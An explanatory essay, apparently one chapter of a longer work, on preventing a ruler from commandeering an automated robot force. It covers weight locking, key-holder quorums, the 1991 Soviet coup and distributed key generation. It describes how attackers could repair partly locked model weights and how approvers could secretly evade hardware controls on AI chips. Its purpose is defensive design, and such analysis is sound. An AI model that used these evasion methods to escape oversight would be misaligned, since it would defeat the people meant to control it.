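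This method is too slow for a moving robot. Cheng put the overhead at about 1,000 times, which would turn a 50-millisecond decision into a 50-second one. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, likewise describe cryptographic methods of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation and too slow for real-time use of large language models. The method also works only on whole numbers, so engineers have to round the weights, which may make the model perform worse. Each result also comes out encrypted, so the key holders would have to decrypt every one. A robot that made ten decisions a second would need replies from five holders' computers ten times a second, over a network that an enemy could jam. The holders would have to automate their replies, so they would no longer be judging the robot's decisions.

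### Locks that withhold only some of the weights

Some researchers have tried to lock a model by withholding a small part of it. Only that part needs protected hardware, while the rest runs at full speed on an ordinary processor. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AdaLoc. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and sets the weights of the top 5% to zero. The "key" is a list of the missing values and their positions, so it is a piece of the model and not a cryptographic key. When authorised users retrain the model for a new task, they change only the weights in the key, so the owner never has to send out the rest again.

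Without the key, the models did little better than random guessing. An image classifier choosing among 100 categories fell from 81.4% accuracy to 1.2%, where guessing would score 1%. A language model sorting news into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3%, where guessing would score 25%.

Three earlier locks failed the harder test of retraining. Wang and colleagues trained locked models on new image tasks and then used them without the key. The models with earlier locks scored between 76% and 93%, because the training had changed weights throughout the network and the missing key no longer disabled it. AdaLoc's models still scored no better than guessing when authorised users had trained only the key.

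An attacker would not limit the attack to the key, so Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the locked model and up to 20% of the training data and could retrain the model freely. The table gives the attacker's best results.

| Image task | Random guessing | Attacker after retraining | Authorised user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 types of clothing) | 10% | 28.3% | 92.60% |
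| CIFAR-10 (10 types of object) | 10% | 26.6% | 91.26% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 types of object) | 1% | 6.1% | 88.88% |

The attacker recovered little, which is good evidence that AdaLoc hinders a thief with limited data. It is weaker evidence that AdaLoc would hinder a ruler, who may own all the training data and the computers that trained the model. The experiment covered classifiers, and Wang and colleagues say the choice of key could be less stable in generative models, where abilities may be spread more widely. They did not test an attacker who trains a new model on the locked model's outputs or adds new components to the locked one. For those attacks they relied on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker, one of the three locks that had failed their own retraining comparison. They also did not analyse an attacker who exploits the rule for choosing the key, although the zeros in the file show exactly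 which weights are missing.

The near-total failure of the locked models is an experimental finding, and the theorem that Wang and colleagues prove does not guarantee it for other models. The theorem gives an upper bound on the variance of a network's output and shows that zeroing a fraction α of the weights in each of L layers multiplies the main term of the bound by at most (1 − α)^L. With α = 0.05 and 12 layers, the factor is 0.95^12, or about 0.54, so the main term is guaranteed to fall by only about 46%. The variance also describes how the output for one fixed input would vary if the weights were drawn at random, not how well the network tells one input from another.

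An attacker may be able to repair a partly locked model by retraining it, because any values that make the model work can replace the missing ones. He still has the other 95% of the weights, which contain much of what the model learned, and training data can supply the rest. Retraining doesn't require finding the original values, so it avoids the search behind an estimate, cited by Wang and colleagues, that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a locked network.

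Yang and colleagues offer a stricter way to judge such schemes. They studied methods for publishing a model in altered form, so that people can run it without having the original weights, and they defined security by three contests that an attacker should not be able to win:

- Weight recovery: the attacker gets the published version and wins by producing weights very close to the originals.
- Efficient inference: he wins by getting the model's answers more cheaply than the published version allows.
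- Indistinguishability: he sees two different sets of original weights and one published version, and has to say which set it came from. His advantage is 2 × |P(correct) − ½|, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

They proved, under some assumptions about the computation required, that a scheme secure in either of the last two contests is also secure against weight recovery. This is because an attacker who can recover the weights can run them efficiently and compare them with the two candidates, so he wins the other two contests as well.

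Yang and colleagues then examined TaylorMLP, a published scheme that replaces some weights with numbers calculated from them and deliberately slows the model by up to eight times. It has no secret key. In six language models, they recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The largest model took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor and cost about $0.22. The TaylorMLP paper reports detailed measurements of the scheme's accuracy and speed, but it contains no definition of security and no proof that the scheme is secure.

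That attack does not carry over to AdaLoc, since AdaLoc leaves values out, whereas TaylorMLP's published numbers still determined the original weights almost completely. But AdaLoc fails the indistinguishability contest, because an attacker can compare the 95% of weights he can see with the two candidates. It may well pass the weight-recovery contest, which Yang and colleagues consider too weak for practical use. The attacker does not receive the training data in any of the three contests, so even a proof of security in all of them would not establish security against a ruler who has the data.

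Encrypting every weight avoids most of this trouble. The ciphertext reveals nothing except the size of the file, so an attacker has nothing to repair and must train a model from the beginning. The key holders' work is the same either way, since they unlock only the data key. The remaining argument for a partial lock is that secure memory is limited. According to Wang and colleagues, it is typically about 10 MB on the kind of chip found in small devices. But 5% of a 100 GB model is 5 GB, about 500 times that amount, so the weights in a partial lock of this kind would not fit either.

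### Where the comparison with warheads fails

An owner who reads the weights out of one robot has the model for all 2,000, and for machines that never had a lock, whereas a thief who defeats the lock on one warhead has only that warhead. The nuclear targets apply to each weapon separately, which is not enough for weights that can be copied. If each robot independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of having its weights read out, the chance of this happening to at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. To reduce the risk for the whole fleet to one in a million, the risk for each robot would have to be about one in two billion.

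Even that calculation overstates the lock's security, because the failures would not be independent. The robots use identical chips, so a flaw in one is present in all of them, and an attacker looks for the weakest point instead of encountering faults at random. Nuclear engineers can multiply small probabilities because fires and crashes are not aimed at a plant's weak points, but the same method underestimates the risk of a deliberate attack.

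Destroying the protected object is also less useful for a robot than for a warhead. A warhead's active protection system can ruin the warhead, so an attacker who makes a mistake loses it. If a robot erases its encrypted weights when someone opens its case, the owner only has to copy the file again from a backup.

Erasure does help once a robot is unlocked. The designer can keep the data key and the readable weights only in memory that goes blank when the power fails or the case opens, so that they are erased before the casing gives way. This is the nearest equivalent of a weak link. A failed attempt destroys one copy of the model, and perhaps one robot, but the owner has many more to try. A ruler with 2,000 robots who ruined a hundred unlocked ones before he succeeded would still have 1,900, and the copy he obtained could run them if their chips accepted his software.

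## Choosing how many key holders must agree

Once every weight is encrypted, the strength of the lock depends on the people who hold the key shares. Requiring more of them to agree makes it harder for a small conspiracy to start the force, but more likely that an illness or a quarrel will stop it.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners face the same trade-off. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma: the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never launch otherwise. According to War on the Rocks, deterrence is usually thought to depend on certain retaliation, even after a surprise attack, while political control depends on barriers against accidents and unauthorised use. Each added barrier might not open in time, but removing a barrier, or letting more people open it, makes misuse easier.

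Strategists use "positive control" for arrangements that ensure a weapon can be used, and "negative control" for those that prevent its misuse. Narang (2020) notes that some states cannot accept a force that would "fail impotent" in the worst case. They may therefore change their system of control as a crisis develops, which affects the risk of deliberate, accidental and unauthorised use.

In a quorum lock, "always" requires that at least k of the n holders can be reached and will approve a proper request, and "never" requires that fewer than k will approve an improper one. For a fixed n, raising k makes misuse harder and lockouts more likely. It also shrinks the blocking group, the smallest number of holders who can stop the system by refusing. That number is n − k + 1, or 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 in the patrol-robot example.

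### Calculating the two risks

Suppose each holder is available with probability a and would join in misuse with probability c, and that no holder's state affects another's. The binomial formula then gives both risks:

- P(at least k available) = Σ C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i)
- P(at least k corrupt) = Σ C(n, i) × c^i × (1 − c)^(n − i)

Each sum runs from i = k to i = n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. For a two-of-three rule with a = 0.95, the chance that all three are available is 0.95³, or 85.7%. The chance that exactly two are available is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 13.5%. The chance that at least two are available is the sum of these, 99.3%.

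The table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable and, separately, a 5% chance of being corrupt. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people in such a post would take a bribe.

| Rule | Enough holders available | Enough holders corrupt | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 95% | 5% | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 0.0125% | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 0.73% | 2 |
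| 3-of-5 | 99.88% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 99.62% | 0.0006% | 3 |

Adding holders can reduce the risks of both misuse and lockout, as three-of-five does compared with two-of-three. With only three holders, reducing one risk increases the other. Three-of-three makes misuse 58 times less likely than two-of-three, but one attempt in seven fails because a holder is missing. On these figures, three-of-three is the better rule only if misuse would do more than 19 times as much harm as a lockout.

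If every key holder must take part, one lost key can make the encrypted data unreadable. This happened in 2025, when the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of academic cryptographers, held an online election for three directors and four officers. Each of the three members of its election committee held part of the key needed to decrypt the tally (IACR 2025). All three parts were required so that no two members could collude to read individual votes or fix the result. One member, Moti Yung, lost his part, so nobody could ever read the result. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

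heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. They have since changed the rule to two-of-three, according to NDTV. Yung resigned as a trustee, Michel Abdalla replaced him, and the association scheduled a new vote from 21 November to 20 December 2025. Members could simply vote again, but the owner of a robot force could not recover so easily, since keeping a spare readable copy of the weights would defeat the lock.

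For the patrol robots, five-of-seven has about three times the lockout risk of three-of-five, its closest alternative, but about 1/190 of the misuse risk. Five-of-seven is the better rule if a coup would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a lockout, and most people would accept that it is for a police force. The answer is less obvious for air defence during an invasion.

Corrupt key holders can also sabotage the force by refusing to agree. The chance that at least three of the seven holders are corrupt, which is enough to block it, is 0.38%. That is more than 600 times the chance that five are corrupt, which is enough to start it. A foreign intelligence service that could never bribe enough holders to start the force might still bribe enough to shut it down.

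### When holders fail together

All these figures depend on the holders acting independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one person can replace or coerce five of the seven. The total risk of misuse is then about 1.0006%, roughly 1,700 times the 0.0006% in the table. Adding more holders whom the same person can control will not reduce it.

A president who appoints all seven holders may need to replace only a few of them to get five who agree. Holders in one ministry answer to the same minister, and holders who use the same model of device can lose their shares to the same software flaw. Shared risks also reduce availability. If there is a 1% chance that a single attack on the capital would cut off three holders at once, the chance that five of the seven are available falls from 99.62% to about 98.6%. A designer should therefore find the smallest number of people who could together command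 five holders, and treat that number as the real quorum.

The Soviet Union came close to testing this during the coup of August 1991. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates testimony from a book by the coup's prosecutors. Three people had terminals for authorising a nuclear strike: President Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. The witnesses closest to the system disagree with one another, and none of them describes the rule often given in popular accounts, that any two of the three could act together.

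Accounts differ on how many Soviet officials had to agree to a nuclear strike. Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for 30 years, told a US Senate subcommittee that the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff all had to authorise any use except retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). During the coup, the Soviet scientist Sagdeyev had told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the chief of staff combined two sets of codes, one held by Gorbachev and one by Yazov. Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, said that each of the three could use the codes to authorise a strike, The Moscow Times reports. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the General Staff division that connected the president to the strategic forces, testified that the whole system stopped working if the president's terminal was disconnected.

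The difference matters because Yazov and Moiseyev both supported the coup.

| Account | Who had to act | Could Yazov and Moiseyev have met the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Popular version | any two of the three | yes |
| Pavlov | all three, except in retaliation | only with Gorbachev's approval |
| Sagdeyev | the chief of staff, with the codes of the other two | only with Gorbachev's codes |
| Stepankov | any one of the three | yes |
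| Boldyrev | the president's terminal had to be connected | no, once it was cut off |

Boldyrev was probably the best placed to know, and Pavlov's account broadly agrees with his, so the two-of-three rule is doubtful. If it existed, it would have failed completely, because two of the three holders were on the same side from the start.

The plotters removed Gorbachev from the system without having to break any lock. His terminal was with officers in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his holiday home. At 16:32 on 18 August, those officers lost their lines to Moscow and their direct line to him, all of which the KGB controlled. The next day they flew to Moscow with the terminal, its memory erased, and operators there deactivated the other two terminals. The General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike without the president, according to the head of the Soviet Military-Industrial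 Commission.

Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to take control of the strategic weapons, and that the weakness was political. The General Staff officers who supervised the terminal let the secret police cut off their commander-in-chief. But the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Bruce Blair told the Senate hearing he found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle was individual commanders' opposition. US senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about control of the weapons on 2 September and, according to the National Security Archive (2021), "was not reassured".

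An automated force would have no such commanders between the key holders and the weapons. Each holder would also need a line of communication that neither the ruler nor another holder controls. Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and by 2004 a service that answered only to the president ran presidential communications. This arrangement protects a president from being cut off, but it would also let the president cut off other holders if their lines ran through the same service.

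### Different thresholds for different decisions

One key can have more than one quorum. The domain name system, which translates internet names into network addresses, has a signing key for its top level, the root zone, that lets computers check that the answers they receive are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds for this key. Three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their credentials to activate the tamper-resistant device that holds it. Five of seven share holders must take part to rebuild the master key that protects the backups. Both groups come from separate organisations with no ties to the bodies that run the root zone.

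With the same 5% figures, three-of-seven swaps the two risks of five-of-seven. The probability of a lockout is 0.0006%, and the probability that at least three officers are corrupt is 0.38%. The policy does not explain the choice, but the lower threshold makes sense because the device stays in a guarded facility, where three corrupt officers would still have to get in and use it unnoticed. The protection comes from the cards, the building and the presence of three people, and the policy even publishes the PIN for all the officers' smartcards, 11223344. Unlike the eight zeros that Minuteman crews reportedly knew, this PIN is not meant to keep anyone out. A robot patrolling a street has no guarded building, so it would need the higher threshold for ordinary use as well.

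A proposal for AI chips makes the difference between thresholds central. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe chips with a built-in security processor that can enforce rules about how they are used. The third part of the series, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sets out how several states might control those rules together:

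1. A change to the rules takes the form of new firmware, which every approver must sign. The approvers would be major states or groups of states.
2. Each version of the firmware expires after a set time, for example three months, and a chip whose firmware has expired locks down.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a smaller fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

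Unanimity protects each approver against rules aimed at it, and expiry forces everyone to move to the latest version. Without the third step, a majority vote to extend the old rules, the combination would let any approver shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. If five approvers are each independently 5% likely to refuse or be absent, a unanimous vote fails 23% of the time, while a majority extension fails only 0.12% of the time. A stalled negotiation would therefore usually leave the old rules in place.

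Lowering the threshold for extensions carries a risk, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If a single approver could extend the old rules, it might publicly sign a stricter version and secretly prolong the old one for its own data centres. If the threshold is too high, a group can again block extensions to force concessions from the rest. For example, if two of three approvers must agree, any two could refuse an extension unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips prove which version they run, and keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that the approver cannot sign two conflicting versions.

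The paper also considers an ordinary k-of-n vote among many states, in which a major state would want enough votes to block new rules alone. It puts this number at n − k, but blocking takes n − k + 1. If a rule needs seven of 10 votes and one state holds three, the other states still have the seven they need, so that state would need four votes to block the rule.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the series, applies a similar idea to different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while adjusting a setting within a fixed range might need a smaller majority. It adds that an update could change how the chip accepts future updates. A designer should require the highest threshold for such changes, because otherwise the people who can adjust a minor setting could vote to make themselves the only approvers.

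For the patrol robots, five of seven holders could renew the lease on the existing model, while replacing the model would take all seven. If each holder is independently unavailable 5% of the time, all seven are available only 70% of the time, but a new model can usually wait a week. However, one hostile holder could delay an urgent repair to a model with a dangerous fault. Replacing a holder should also take fewer than all seven, since a corrupt holder could otherwise veto his own removal.

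### What silence should mean

If the holders do not answer, the robots must either stop (a fail-closed system) or carry on (a fail-open system).

A fail-open lock lets a robot keep running when the key holders don't answer. The robot must therefore already have the key, and the holders can only object. A ruler could stop them from objecting without bribes or threats by cutting their telephone lines, as the KGB cut Gorbachev's. Only a fail-closed lock, which stops the robots when the holders don't answer, would make him need their approval.

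The same rule also makes the key holders targets in war. An enemy who could not destroy 2,000 robots might kill or isolate three key holders and wait for the lease to run out. Refusal can also help a plotter. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver who had secretly bypassed the lock on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Similarly, a general with a few hundred unlocked robots and three friendly key holders could freeze the rest of the force just before he moved. He would then have the active 10% that Davidson thought enough for a coup. A fail-closed lock is therefore safe only if no substantial part of the force is outside it and there are still soldiers and police who can act when the robots stop.

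A compromise is to let the robots fall back to a less dangerous mode. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset", under which a chip with expired rules could still run small computations, but they expect it to be very difficult to build in early versions. An easier version for a robot might be a small unencrypted program that can drive it back to its depot but cannot aim or fire. The owner could read and alter this program, so the fallback is acceptable only if the gun has its own lock.

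### How long a lease should last

A shorter lease gives the holders more control but creates more opportunities for failure. The table shows the chance that at least one five-of-seven renewal fails in a year, assuming the holders make one attempt at each renewal and the attempts are independent.

| Lease | Renewals a year | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 1.5% |
| 30 days | 12 | 4.4% |
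| 7 days | 52 | 18% |
| 1 day | 365 | 75% |

These estimates are pessimistic, because holders can start trying well before the lease expires. Someone who is ill on Monday may be able to sign on Thursday. A seven-day lease that holders begin renewing on the second day gives them several chances to sign, while a one-day lease gives them almost none.

A coup can be over before even a one-week lease expires. The 1991 Soviet attempt lasted from 18 to 21 August. If the holders had renewed a 30-day lease the day before it began, they could not have stopped the robots by withholding approval until weeks after it ended. A designer can add an order to stop immediately, signed by a few holders, but the robot has to receive and obey it. A ruler could jam the signal or delete the code that checks for it, so the order is a weaker safeguard than the expiry of a key.

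Expiry dates raise a similar problem. If units have different dates, a dispute among the holders leaves part of the force running while the rest is frozen, which could give a plotter his 10%. A common date avoids this, but it reveals to an enemy exactly when the force is most vulnerable.

The root-zone operator keeps each approval short without requiring people to meet every time one expires. Each signature on the root zone's keys is valid for at most 21 days, but the officers can prepare signatures that expire up to 180 days ahead, so one meeting can cover several months with a series of short approvals. If an armed force did the same, anyone who seized the prepared approvals could run its systems for months without the key holders.

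### Emergency powers and their cost

Any government that adopts a quorum lock will ask what happens if the key holders are dead or unreachable during an attack. For nuclear weapons, the answer was pre-delegation, or giving commanders authority in advance. A Carnegie Endowment book chapter that starts from a memorandum by President Eisenhower describes pre-delegation as approving military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used".

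Delegating authority to lower-level commanders helps the force survive the loss of its leaders, but Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that it also makes nuclear use more likely. If those commanders can use the weapons early in a crisis, a conflict may escalate to nuclear use even if neither side has formally crossed a red line. His argument is about confrontations between states. Inside one country, the commander with emergency authority might be the person the lock was meant to restrain.

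A lock with an emergency override is at most as secure as the override. If one officer has an emergency key and is 5% likely to be corrupt, the risk of misuse rises from 0.0006% to about 5%. If the number of holders who must agree drops from five to three in an emergency, the risk rises to 0.38%. Someone must also decide that an emergency exists, and a ruler planning a coup has a strong incentive to declare one.

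The root-zone policy deals with emergencies without reducing the number of people who must agree. If the operator reasonably fears that officers will be unable to meet, they can sign further ahead than usual, with the consent of both organisations that operate the root zone's keys and approval from their executives. The operator added this provision in April 2020, presumably because the pandemic had made travel difficult. The equivalent for the robots would be a 90-day lease, approved by five holders while they could still be reached. The country would have weaker control for three months, but no single person could bring that about.

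Another option is to give each of the seven holders a deputy who can also use the share. If holder and deputy are unavailable or corrupt independently of each other, both would be unavailable only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of a lockout falls from 0.38% to about one in two million. But either could misuse the share, so the chance that a share is in corrupt hands rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the risk of misuse rises from 0.0006% to 0.016%. That is 26 times higher but still far below the 0.38% risk under an emergency three-holder rule. The advantage disappears if each deputy works for the holder or in the same building, because one threat or one bomb would then reach both.

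## Creating the key so that nobody ever holds all of it

The risk figures for a five-of-seven lock apply only if nobody has the whole key. If one official generated it and kept a copy, he can open the lock alone, however many shares he handed out afterwards. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key, and since the early 1990s how a group can create a key that is split among its members from the start.

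### Splitting a key with a polynomial

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five there must be a padlock that those five cannot open, which makes 462 padlocks. Each scientist needs a key to every padlock whose group leaves him out, so each carries 252 keys.

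Shamir replaced the padlocks with a curve. Just as two points determine a line, k points determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1. Someone who wants to split a secret number among n holders, so that any k can recover it, proceeds as follows:

1. He picks a prime number p larger than both the secret and n. From then on he works modulo p, meaning that he keeps only the remainder after dividing by p.
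2. He writes down f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹, where a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random.
3. He gives holder 1 the value f(1), holder 2 the value f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which he gives to nobody.

For the patrol robots, the polynomial f has degree 4, and the seven shares are f(1) to f(7). Any five shares determine the polynomial, so their holders can recover the secret, f(0), by interpolation. This takes only a weighted sum of the five shares. Holder i's weight is the product of j ÷ (j − i) over every other participating holder j. The weights depend only on who takes part, so anyone can calculate them.

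Four holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret, no matter how fast their computer is. For every number that might be the secret, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 4 passes through it and their four points, and all of these polynomials are equally likely.

One person can hold several shares. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque and gives the president three, each vice-president two and each executive one, so the president can sign alone. An inspector of a quorum lock therefore has to check how many shares each person holds as well as the threshold, since a lock that needs three shares may need only one person.

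### The trusted dealer

Shamir's method needs someone to choose the polynomial. Cryptographers call this person the trusted dealer, because he knows the secret and every share, and the others must trust him not to keep them. The shares he hands out are the same whether he keeps a copy of the secret or destroys it, so no test of the shares can show which he did, and neither can any later ceremony. Witnesses can watch him smash the computer that made the key, but they can't tell whether he copied the key first. If the lock is meant to stop a ruler from using the force alone, the dealer would probably be someone who works for that ruler.

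A dealer could also hand out inconsistent shares, and the holders might not notice until they needed the key. Feldman's *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* gives holders a way to check their shares without consulting one another. It relies on the fact that anyone can raise a fixed number *g*, called the generator, to the power *a* and take the remainder modulo a large prime, but with numbers of the size used in practice, nobody knows a feasible way to recover *a* from the result.

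The dealer publishes g raised to the power of each coefficient. These values are called commitments because he cannot change a coefficient afterwards without everyone noticing. Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so holder i can combine the commitments into g to the power f(i) and check that this equals g raised to the power of his own share. Feldman's check lets holders detect bad shares, but not whether the dealer has kept the secret.

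### Everyone deals

The holders can do without a trusted dealer if each of them deals a secret of his own and the key is the sum of these secrets. Pedersen, in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, describes how several people can jointly choose a secret and distribute it so that each can check his part. The simplest version of distributed key generation has five steps:

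1. Each holder picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1.
2. Each publishes commitments to its coefficients.
3. Each privately sends every other holder the value of the polynomial at that holder's number.
4. Each checks the values he receives against the commitments and complains publicly about any that fail. A dealer who cannot answer a complaint with a correct value is excluded.
5. Each adds up the values from the remaining dealers. The total is his share of the key.

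The public key is the product of the dealers' first commitments, and nobody ever calculates the private key.

In a small example with three holders, any two of whom can act, the shares are numbers modulo 11 and the commitments are powers of 2 modulo 23. These primes work together because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, so the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.

| Dealer | Polynomial | Sent to holder 1 | Sent to holder 2 | Sent to holder 3 | Commitments |
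|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 3 + 4x | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8, 16 |
| Holder 2 | 5 + x | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9, 2 |
| Holder 3 | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 | 13, 8 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 4 + 8x | 1 | 9 | 6 | |

Holder 3 receives a 4 from holder 1 and checks it. He computes 2⁴ = 16. From holder 1's commitments he computes 8 × 16³, which is also 16 modulo 23, so he accepts the value. If holder 1 had sent a 5, holder 3 would have got 2⁵, which is 9 modulo 23, and would have complained.

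The holders' shares of the key are 1, 9 and 6. Anyone can calculate the public key from the first commitments, since 8 × 9 × 13 = 936, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. The private key is 4, because 2⁴ = 16, but no holder has seen that number. The last row's polynomial, 4 + 8x, never appears on anyone's computer either.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 now pool their shares, which are 1 and 6. Modulo 11, holder 1's weight is 3 ÷ (3 − 1). Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 1, so the weight is 3 × 6 = 18, which reduces to 7. Holder 3's weight is 1 ÷ (1 − 3), which is 5. Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results gives 7 × 1 + 5 × 6 = 37, which reduces to 4, the private key.

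They can do the same sum in the exponent without showing each other their shares. Holder 1 publishes 2¹ = 2 and holder 3 publishes 2⁶, which leaves 18. Anyone can then calculate 2⁷ × 18⁵, which leaves 16, the public key. Threshold decryption works the same way, so the holders can use the private key without ever assembling it.

From his share alone, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through (1, 1). The private key could be 5, with the line 5 + 7x, or any other number from 0 to 10. But he also knows the public key, and with numbers this small he could try all 11 powers of 2 until he got 16. A real private key has about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to try. Once the holders have published the public key, the private key's secrecy depends on the difficulty of finding the exponent from the power, as well as on Shamir's argument.

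### How a cheat can bias the key

In the simple protocol, a holder sees the other commitments before he decides whether to stay in. When holders 1 and 2 have published 8 and 9, holder 3 can work out that the public key will be 16 if he takes part honestly. If he sends a bad value and ignores the complaint, the others exclude him and the key will be 8 × 9 = 72, which is 3 modulo 23. He can therefore choose between the two keys. If he wants a key with some property that half of all keys have, his chance of getting it rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

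A cheating holder has more influence over the key if he publishes last, because he can try thousands of polynomials in private and send the one whose result he likes best. The holders can prevent this by having each holder publish a hash of his commitments before anyone reveals them. The cheater can still influence the key by choosing whether to stay or get himself excluded.

Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin (2007) analyse this flaw and a repair in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*. In the repair, each holder picks a second random polynomial and publishes Pedersen commitments, which combine the coefficients of both polynomials. These reveal nothing about the first polynomial, because any value of its coefficients would match the commitments for some value of the second's. The group decides which holders to exclude while nobody can yet calculate the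 key. Only then do the remaining holders publish the plain commitments that determine the public key. A holder who refuses to publish at this point can't withdraw his contribution, because the others have enough shares of it to rebuild it.

The repair doubles the number of private values and adds rounds of messages, for a total of six by Katz's count in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation*. Katz proves that no one-round protocol can produce an unbiased key, even if only one participant cheats and regardless of what the participants prepare beforehand. He also gives protocols that need two rounds after some preparation. The number of rounds matters to a company that generates many keys. Katz, who works for the key-management firm Dfns, names Dfns, Fireblocks and Coinbase as heavy users of threshold methods. Seven officials who meet once to create a key for a robot force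 can easily complete six rounds.

The harm from the bias depends on what the key is used for. Gennaro and colleagues show that the simple protocol is secure enough for some uses, including threshold Schnorr signatures, a common type of digital signature, though the security proof is then weaker. By a rough calculation, if one key in 10²⁴ had an exploitable weakness, a cheat who could try a million contributions would have about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of getting such a key, which is a far smaller danger than a dealer who keeps a copy. But a proof for signatures does not automatically cover decryption, and the repair adds only a little work, so a designer has little reason to leave it out.

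### Why five-of-seven needs extra care

Katz points out that a fully secure protocol, one that prevents bias and always produces a key, is impossible unless most participants are honest. The usual guarantees hold against up to k − 1 cheats, so the remaining holders must be able to form a quorum of k by themselves. With seven holders, k can be at most four. Shamir recommended the same proportion, n = 2k − 1 holders, because the key can then be recovered after k − 1 shares are lost and stays secret even if k − 1 of the others are stolen.

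A five-of-seven lock falls outside these guarantees, and the consequences can be worse than bias. Suppose three holders collude and one of them publishes his commitments last in the simple protocol. He picks a private key and chooses his first commitment so that the product of all seven first commitments is the matching public key. He does not know the secret behind his own commitment, so he cannot deal shares honestly. But his polynomial has degree 4 and therefore five coefficients, so after fixing the first he can still make up a share for each of the four honest holders and calculate his other commitments to fit. The honest holders' checks succeed, his two accomplices do not complain, and he has the whole key.

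The repaired protocol does not stop this by itself, because it also assumes that enough holders are honest to form a quorum. The standard defence is to make each holder prove that he knows the number behind his first commitment, without revealing that number. This cheat could not have given such a proof. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* presents a variant of Feldman's method and proves it secure for groups in which most members may cheat.

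Lowering the threshold to four instead would make misuse about 32 times more likely, on the 5% figures used earlier, for as long as the lock is in service. It is better to keep five-of-seven and use a protocol built for a dishonest majority. Any three holders could stall such a protocol by refusing to take part, but this matters much less at creation than later, because no robot depends on the key yet. The group can replace the holders who refused and start again.

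The protocols also assume that holders can send each other private messages and be sure who sent them, and that everyone receives the same version of each public announcement. A ruler who controls the network could break both assumptions by posing to each holder as the other six. The holders can prevent this by meeting in person, reading a hash of the final public key aloud, and later checking that the engineers locked the weights with that key.

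He might also wait until the ceremony is under way and then arrest or threaten whichever holder looks weakest. Cryptographers call this adaptive corruption, and many security proofs don't cover it. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* gives a three-round protocol that does, but again only if a majority of the holders are honest.

### Other ways to start

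The simplest alternative is to use a tamper-resistant device as the dealer. It generates the key, gives each holder a share and erases the rest. The holders then have to trust the manufacturer and whoever loaded the device's firmware. An audit can examine the design and a few samples, but the holders still have to trust that their own device matches them. That may be good enough for a bank, which has no motive to steal its own key, but a government could order a manufacturer on its territory to build a compromised unit.

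Witnesses can make cheating harder by buying the computer at random from a shop, keeping it off any network, filming the event and publishing the script in advance. But they can't observe where the random numbers come from, and a program whose author can predict its "random" choices produces a key that looks like any other. Witnesses are more useful at a distributed ceremony, where they can check that seven people arrived with seven separate devices and that nobody touched anyone else's.

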